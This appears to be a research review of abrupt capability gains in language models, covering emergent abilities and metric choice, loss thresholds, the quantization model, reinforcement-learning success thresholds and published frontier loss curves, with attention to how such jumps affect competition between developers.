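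Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between strategies. When they used a penalty to suppress grammatical attention, BERT learned another useful way to predict words, starting at about step 6,000. Ordinary training seems to crowd that strategy out. Results depended heavily on when they lifted the penalty, and were worst when they lifted it in the middle of that transition. A developer who knew this could have trained a better model from the same data, but the benefit was no longer significant after longer training, so a rival without the method could have caught up by training longer.

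### Jumps at random steps

More recently, Baherwani and colleagues examined whether jumps like these come at predictable times. When they had Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, the jumps came at different steps in different runs. The same was true of three other skills: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something. In the last task, a model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

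To find what had changed at each jump, they ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint without the skill and the first checkpoint with it. They then replaced only the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the earlier model with those from the later one. This recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could already do the rest of the calculation, but its attention went to the wrong tokens. In the repeated sequence, the heads that mattered included one that attends to the previous token and one that copies, much like the pair behind induction.

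Finding the right tokens is harder in a longer text. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with rows of coloured cells, where a fixed rule determines each new cell from three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers added a bonus to attention on the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Models with more attention heads also learned faster, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern.

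A better architecture could shorten the search much more. On a related puzzle, MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed rule for mixing positions, learned the correct pattern about ten times as fast as a transformer, though it did worse on the coloured cells. Training first on artificial data also made some skills appear earlier in a small trial with four random starting points. If one developer kept secret a method that reliably removed such plateaus, its models would acquire many skills earlier than its rivals' models. So far the evidence for such a method comes from toy puzzles and models with 160 million parameters.

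How much luck is involved depends on what one measures. The results above come from single prompts. Within one run, performance jumped at different steps on different prompts that tested the same copying skill, even though the model used many of the same heads for them. A benchmark with hundreds of questions would average over these jumps and show a more gradual rise, which probably explains why other researchers found less randomness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues, abilities generally emerged at similar stages across runs, though a few runs differed substantially.

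Luck mattered less as models grew, which is the most important result for competition. Above a certain size, every run learned to continue the repeated sequence. If the same holds for harder skills, a developer might get a skill early by luck, but a rival could get it reliably by training a somewhat larger model. Baherwani and colleagues caution that the skills they studied are elementary and that all their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters.

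### An early change inside Pythia-1.4B

A larger Pythia model shows a sudden change much earlier in training, in its internal states. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe those states with two numbers. As a document passes through a layer, each token has a vector that represents it. Let δ be the distance between the average vector of one document and the average over the other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary within the document. The two numbers are

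distinguishability: u = δ² / √(tr C²)

dimension: d = (tr C)² / tr C²

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A high u means that a token's vector reveals which document it came from. If the variation within a document spreads evenly over 50 directions, d is 50.

Each layer gives a point on a graph of u against d, and successive layers trace a path. In eight trained models from five families, the paths all entered the same small region and stayed there. In 156 networks with random parameters, most paths drifted away from that region. Some drifted towards a state where all the tokens in a document look alike, and others towards one where documents are hard to tell apart.

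Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost none of the states in its deeper layers were in the region where trained models settle, but at step 512 the vast majority were. A measure of how strongly the movement from one layer to the next depends on the previous movement fell to near zero in the same interval. The rate at which neighbouring paths draw together turned positive without a jump.

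Steps 256 and 512 are neighbouring checkpoints, so the change may have taken anything from a few steps to about 250. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so step 512 comes after about 1.1 billion tokens, well before induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models. Unless induction heads form unusually early in Pythia, the change is a separate event. It fits better with Billa's results on another Pythia model, whose internal states also contracted and recovered within the first thousand steps.

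Jumps in measures like these can come from the way the measure is calculated. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained finished models further on ten sentences in which the right word had a close synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". Their measure of the model's preference jumped sharply, as if the model had reorganised how it represented the words. But the jumps persisted when they froze the stored word vectors, which ruled out such a reorganisation. The sharpness came from the last step of the calculation, which converts scores into probabilities.

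Song and colleagues' measures do not use output probabilities, so that explanation does not apply to them. But one measure, the share of states inside a region, depends on a boundary, and a steady drift across it can look like a jump. The other measure has no such boundary, so its fall is better evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument. Several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which would be unlikely if the jump came from the choice of any one measure.

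It is also unclear what the change in Pythia-1.4B means for the model's abilities. The change came 0.4% of the way through training, and all eight finished models ended up in the same region. Like the formation of induction heads, it appears to be a stage that every working language model passes through.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Most of the public debate about sudden abilities is about comparisons between finished models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues proposed the idea of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They were mainly concerned that these abilities are hard to predict, because if small models all score at chance, extrapolating from their scores gives no warning that a larger model will succeed.

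Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that how researchers score answers can create the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (−ln p) | Accuracy on the whole answer |
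|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The model improves a great deal from 0.50 to 0.80 but still fails nearly nine times in ten. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 takes it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. A pass mark exaggerates the apparent jump further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of model size, but the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The reported result then goes from 0 to 1 at a single size.

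Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in real models. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems, and the apparent jump disappeared when the researchers gave credit for each correct digit. Chen and colleagues recall a similar pattern in chess, where only large models could find checkmate in one move, but smaller models had been getting steadily better at suggesting legal moves.

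The choice of metric does not explain every case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where performance still jumps under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticises a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which results count as emergent. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic divides the total gain of 85 points by the median gain between neighbours, which is 10 points. The result, 8.5, falls below their threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

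Repeated training runs give stronger evidence against the idea that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add, starting from different random parameters. The results fell into separate groups of successes and failures, and the groups remained when the score was replaced with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token in the answer. All-or-nothing scoring might exaggerate the difference between the groups, but it would not explain a gap on a continuous scale. Baherwani and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, and still saw abrupt changes within each run.

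Another objection is that the tests may not measure separate abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language combined. On this view, a large model that solves a new kind of puzzle from a few examples in its prompt has not acquired a separate ability to solve such puzzles. One underlying improvement would then account for many apparent jumps. The early formation of induction heads cannot be that improvement by itself, since Olsson and colleagues found about the same amount of in-context learning in small and large models. However, larger models may use more sophisticated mechanisms that the study's simple score for in-context learning does not distinguish.

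Even when a jump comes from the choice of metric, customers may experience a sudden improvement. A program with one wrong token may not run, and customers are unlikely to pay for a proof that is 95% correct. But such a jump gives only a limited lead. Suppose a follower makes twice as many errors per token as the leader. When the leader gets 95% of tokens right, the follower gets 90%, and they score 60% and 35% on ten-token answers. For longer answers and correspondingly smaller error rates, the largest possible gap is still about 25 percentage points. This is because if the leader scores y on whole answers, the follower scores about y², and y − y² is never more than one quarter.

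A small difference in accuracy per token can produce a large ratio between two models' success rates on long answers. On a 100-token answer, a model with 0.975 accuracy per token succeeds about 8% of the time, and one with 0.95 succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If a computer can check answers quickly, as it can for many mathematical proofs and some software attacks, both developers can keep trying until they succeed, but the follower needs about 13 times as many attempts on average. That may give the leader a real advantage in a race for one valuable result, though a rival with enough chips could run the extra attempts.

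### Thresholds in the loss

Model size is an awkward measure of progress, because a small model with plenty of good training data can beat a larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore plots ability against pretraining loss.

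They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They saved checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with different sizes and amounts of training, showed the same relationship between loss and performance.

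On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in both English and Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are simply harder, but they don't explain why exams and mathematics problems share a threshold.

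To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. It stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. This improved even before the threshold, which might seem to support the mirage explanation. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of one quarter has a Brier score of

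(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and the models were only approaching that value. They were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at picking the right one. The threshold therefore survives both measures, though Du and colleagues did not repeat this check for the mathematics problems.

What happens at the threshold is a change of slope. Accuracy on MMLU starts to climb from 25%, and it climbs gradually. In the terms of a race, a developer that crosses first begins to pull ahead of a rival still at chance, and the rival starts to improve as soon as it crosses too. How long that takes depends on how the loss falls with model size. With a fixed amount of training data, Du and colleagues use the standard formula

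L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and N₀ and a are constants. If the threshold is at a loss of η, the smallest model that can reach it has

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

parameters. A typical value for the exponent a is 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia. At that value, a rival whose reducible loss is 1% above the threshold needs a model about 13% larger. A rival 5% above it needs one nearly twice as large. Small differences in loss can thus require large differences in spending, but a rival can also lower its loss by using more or better data.

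The value of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so nobody can use it to determine another developer's position. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not have further thresholds to cross.

### How sudden skills produce a smooth loss

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which explains a smooth loss as the sum of many abrupt gains in discrete skills, also shows how little each gain contributes. Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used. In the model, the text requires skill k with a frequency of

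p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose also that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies. After the network has learned the first n skills, the reducible loss that remains comes from all the others:

remaining loss ∝ Σ p(k) for k > n ≈ n^−α / α

This is a power law in n. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the loss falls as a power law with size, as it does in practice.

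The same formulas give the effect of a single skill. Dividing the frequency of skill n by the loss that remains gives

share of remaining loss removed by skill n ≈ n^−(α+1) / (n^−α / α) = α/n

For α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is one part in 100,000, which is too small to see on a loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that meets these assumptions. It contained 500 sparse parity puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law, and some of the input bits indicated which puzzle to solve. The network's loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the total loss fell smoothly.

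The pattern is less clear in real text. In Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of those tokens depends on many skills. They admit that gradual learning would be a simpler explanation, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

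They also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well, they computed how the model's parameters would need to change to improve each prediction further, and grouped the tokens that called for similar changes. In one group, the tokens continued a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, the group sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

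Michaud and colleagues had only one run per model size, so an apparent jump on a single token could have been noise. Baherwani and colleagues have since provided better evidence for discreteness, using ten runs per size and many checkpoints. They showed that the ability to continue a numbered list, one of the skills the grouping method had found, does appear abruptly within a run.

The assumption that skills are independent looks weaker. In BERT, grammatical ability depended on attention heads that formed first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which learning one skill allows the next to start. The quantization model predicts well how loss falls with model size, but it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The domino model predicts equal exponents for both, which seems closer to published results, although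 it also fails in some cases. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If skills depend on each other like this, one late prerequisite could delay a whole group of skills, and learning it would cause a larger jump than α/n suggests.

### How much a rare skill can matter

A single skill can still matter a lot after a model has learned thousands, even though α/n is then small. The loss weights each skill by its frequency in the training text, which may have little to do with its value. With α = 0.1, the 10,000th skill comes up about once in 266,000 tokens, but an engineer whose work depends on it might need it on every page.

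A missing skill can also block a task that needs many others. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at each of the first nine positions in a ten-token answer, but only 0.01 at the tenth. It will get the whole answer right 0.9% of the time. If it learns the missing skill and reaches 0.99 on the tenth token, it will succeed 90% of the time. Its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.01. If one in 266,000 tokens is of this kind, the average loss falls by less than 0.00002.

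Even the difference between one generation of models and the next may look small on this scale. Doubling the number of skills from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces the remaining loss by only 7%, since 2^−0.1 is about 0.93. A new model could therefore have acquired something important even if the loss curve is smooth, but a smooth curve is no reason to expect this. The quantization model has no term for usefulness, and most of the additional 10,000 skills might be obscure facts.

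Whether a valuable skill would give its developer a lasting lead depends on why rivals lack it. If rivals have only trained smaller models on similar text, their models should learn the same skills in roughly the same order as they scale up. Rivals could also learn a particular skill sooner by changing their training data. In one version of the quantization model, the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency in the data, so a rival that made examples of the skill ten times as common could learn it in a tenth of the steps. The rival would need to know which skill to aim for, but it could find that out by using the leader's model if the leader sells access.

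Data that rivals cannot obtain would protect a lead better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where text is scarce. Training repeatedly on the same text does not add rare skills that the text lacks, so the number of skills depends on both the size of the model and the amount of distinct data. A rival without suitable examples could not compensate just by training a larger model. It might collect or generate its own examples, which would be easier for programming than for, say, unpublished laboratory results.

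Developers may also be able to predict some of these skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues that trains small models further on examples of a target task. With enough examples, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers measured how the point at which it appears shifts with the number of examples. They used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without extra examples. The method requires choosing a task in advance, so it cannot predict abilities that nobody has thought to test.

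## Sudden learning in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer at every position, even where the model would almost never have guessed it. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts. If it never succeeds at a task, a reward that only separates success from failure gives no information about how to adjust the parameters. Once the model succeeds occasionally, training makes success more frequent, which gives the model more successes to learn from. Its success rate on a task can therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

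### The success-rate threshold

A standard RL method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows where the threshold comes from. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

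Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest questions, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

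If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,024 attempts, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | over 99.9% |

A model tested ten times on a task would probably score zero in any of the first three rows. But RL would have a good chance of finding something to reinforce in the third row and almost no chance in the first, so two models that both score zero before RL can perform very differently after it.

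The threshold also depends on the budget. A developer that can run 102,400 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. More chips can make up for a weaker starting model, but if success is ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as much compute.

A model does not always improve on problems it occasionally solves. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes hard examples on which a model kept receiving rewards throughout training but never improved.

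### Getting a run across the threshold

Long tasks are especially likely to fall below the threshold. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that must carry out L steps in a row and receives a reward only for the final result. Let Δ be the margin between the probability it gives to the right next step and the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Ignoring lucky guesses,

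success rate ≈ Δᴸ

learning signal ∝ Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

If Δ, the chance of completing each step correctly, is 0.8, the model succeeds on a 5-step task about a third of the time, but on a 45-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Raising Δ to 0.9 increases the success rate on the 45-step task to nearly 1 in 100. Practice on short tasks can raise Δ because it improves the same underlying step.

The factor (1 − Δ) explains why a plateau may still occur. As the model masters the short tasks, they stop providing a signal. If the next tasks are only slightly longer, their signal has already begun to grow and progress continues smoothly, but if they are much longer, training nearly stalls before performance on them suddenly improves. In a small experiment with tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps, Huang and colleagues saw only short plateaus. With tasks of 5 and 35 steps, the success rate on the 35-step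 tasks stayed near zero for the whole run.

They found similar behaviour when they trained language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached over 90% accuracy on three-digit or four-digit numbers within 100 steps. When it practised only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters learned from five-digit and even six-digit numbers alone. The same RL method on the same problems can therefore fail completely for one developer and succeed for another whose pretrained model is moderately better.

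A single model can also cross the threshold during pretraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), RL did little for early checkpoints of OLMo-2, even with correct rewards, but became effective as pretraining progressed.

Qu (2026) tested the threshold more directly in *Primitives and Paths*. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models did each operation almost perfectly on its own, but when asked to chain two to four operations, all three scored zero on 150 test problems with 64 attempts at each. After identical RL, two still scored zero, but Gemma-3-1B succeeded on 48% of attempts, averaged over three runs.

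The explanation for the difference was in the training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of them once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. After Qu showed 100 worked examples of chained operations to the two models that had failed, RL brought them to 45% and 31%. A hundred examples would therefore remove most of a leader's advantage of this kind, even if its rivals had seemed to lack the ability entirely.

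### The training curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known RL run started well above the threshold. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The software rewarded it for correct answers and for using the requested format.

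Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This large improvement averaged only six percentage points per thousand steps. The threshold argument predicts a gradual rise here, because at a success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time, although the harder questions would have had much lower success rates.

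The curve does jump at step 8,200, when the score and the length of the answers both rose sharply. DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes the jump to this change. A rival could have made the same change in its own run.

DeepSeek also reports an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of the model, partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait" and began to re-examine its solution. Use of the word "wait" rose suddenly after step 8,000, but reflective words in general had become more common gradually. The longer limit, introduced at about the same time, may have contributed to the surge.

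*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the pretrained model already wrote such phrases before any RL, and that after RL, answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of an "aha" moment, which a surge in one word does not meet. Earlier checkpoints must fail on the problem and rarely change strategy partway through, and the new checkpoint's answers must be right more often when it changes strategy than they are overall.

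### Abrupt gains on unsolved puzzles

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a much clearer jump by choosing problems below the threshold. They adapted Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

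Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of programs passing every test stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

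The model needed both rewards. Partial credit got it to succeed sometimes, and the strict reward then made success reliable. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with some kinds of puzzle. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a correct program, even with partial credit.

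The skill gained in a second jump carried over to related problems, but only a fairly narrow group of them. Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using six kinds of problem. The model sometimes solved these before training, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. After a long plateau, the success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds it had practised separately. It solved fewer than 10% of the hardest versions, and almost never solved problems that needed a different idea, such as finding a path that repeats perfectly.

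Large runs mix thousands of problems, so individual jumps tend to average out, as they do in the pretraining loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the average success rate on 1,000 held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation. The researchers could extrapolate the curve well after about 1,500 GPU hours.

Some of the jumps on single problems may also be noise. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model on 1,024 problems and counted those that went from no correct answer in 64 attempts to at least one. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems made this jump, but 116 went from at least one correct answer to none. A problem that the model always has a 1 in 64 chance of solving would appear unsolved in 37% of such tests, so it could switch back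 and forth without any change in the model.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found a possible warning sign. Failed attempts on problems the model was about to solve had more of their uncertainty in the first fifth of the answer than failed attempts on problems that stayed unsolved. The researchers used this difference to extract a learning signal from groups in which every attempt had failed, and report that the model then solved 10 percentage points more of the AIME 2024 problems when allowed 256 attempts at each. If this holds up elsewhere, a developer could shorten some plateaus without new examples.

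### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

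For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. RL raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it no longer finds a solution that the original model would probably have found eventually.

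Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, improved the model's results however many attempts it was given.

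Later studies support this account for many ordinary RL runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before RL and right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, one OLMo-2 checkpoint gained an average of 27 points on arithmetic from random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were right. Such rewards carry no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. The effect was unstable, and random rewards lowered the score at some other checkpoints.

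Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models their developers started from. Under tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing answers within the limit. Where the original models already finished, the trained ones mostly just answered correctly more often. The share of problems that only the trained model solved exceeded the share that only the original solved by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang re-examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

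The main reply is that most of these runs were too short or used problems that the original model could already solve. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports that RL extends what a model can solve. According to Sun and colleagues, the gains came on tasks where the original model did poorly, such as puzzles with shapes made of letters. Yang's comparison includes a later version, ProRL v2. At the length limit used in training, Yang attributes all of its gain on physics to finishing answers within that limit. The two findings are compatible, because ProRL did not report new abilities in physics.

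Other experiments also found that whether RL extends what a model can solve depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, it then solved fewer problems with 1,024 attempts at each than it had before training. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) likewise found that RL extended what models could solve on a logic puzzle that was probably uncommon in pretraining text.

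Some of these gains may come from combining old skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RL taught models to combine skills if they already had each one, and that the trained models still outperformed the originals when both were given up to 512 attempts. Without the individual skills, RL only amplified what the models had memorised. Having the skills was not enough in Qu's two failed runs, where the models had both but never happened to combine them correctly.

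### What many attempts can settle

If the original model solves a problem by valid reasoning within 1,024 attempts, RL did not create the ability to solve it. Failing all 1,024 attempts is much weaker evidence that RL did create the ability, because the ability may have been very rare rather than absent. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail all 1,024 attempts 99% of the time. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues' results do not prove that RL created a skill from nothing, even though the success rate on their puzzles rose from 0% in 128 attempts to nearly 100%.

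Comparing strategies instead of answers has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Their mathematical analysis shows that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts just by making rare strategies more common.

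The difference may matter little to customers and competitors. A model whose success rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 becomes usable for a new class of problems, whatever caused the rise, especially when answers are hard to check. A company with a reliable checker could run the original model 100,000 times and pick out the one correct answer, but a company without one couldn't tell which answer was correct.

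The distinction matters more for whether rivals can follow. If RL mainly amplifies rare successes, a technique helps only with problems that the pretrained model already solves occasionally. Rivals with similar pretrained models could then make the same gains once they knew the technique. The advantage would last longer if the leader's pretrained model succeeded just often enough for the technique to work and rivals' models succeeded far less often, because the same technique would not help them.

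If RL can also build new combinations, a method for getting past a zero success rate could open problems that had seemed out of reach. Partial credit did this for the Manufactoria puzzles, and a developer that found an equivalent for a valuable scientific or military task might have no competition at first. But a rival that can see the leader's solutions, for instance by buying access to its model, may not need the method. Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds, each using about 20 worked solutions from a stronger model, followed by RL. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it slightly. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the problems were school and competition mathematics, so harder tasks may need many more examples.

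## What frontier developers have measured

Most of the experiments so far used models small enough for a university laboratory. The companies that train the largest models rarely publish comparable figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI released a curve of the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied with its own in December. Each curve has one point per finished model, so neither can show a jump within a training run. They do show how quickly successive models improved and whether that pace changed.

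### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore proposes the loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress, and accepts that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The table gives the main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probability each implies for a typical correct token, e^(−loss).

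| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Further transformative abilities expected | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These small differences in loss compound over the length of a text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of this code e^15 (about three million) times the probability that GPT-4 gives it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) notes that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it remarkable how well it still matches the performance people perceive.

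No theory links a given loss to a given ability, and the loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found applies only to their own text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is an informed guess by someone who has seen OpenAI's unreleased models.

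### The break of early 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, analysed the record two days after OpenAI published it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes

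old rate: (0.91 − 0.76) / 0.022 = 6.8 years

new rate: (0.91 − 0.76) / 0.156 = 0.96 years

At the old rate, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, loss would have reached 0.76 around the start of 2030. The remaining drop to 0.68–0.70 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR estimates the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

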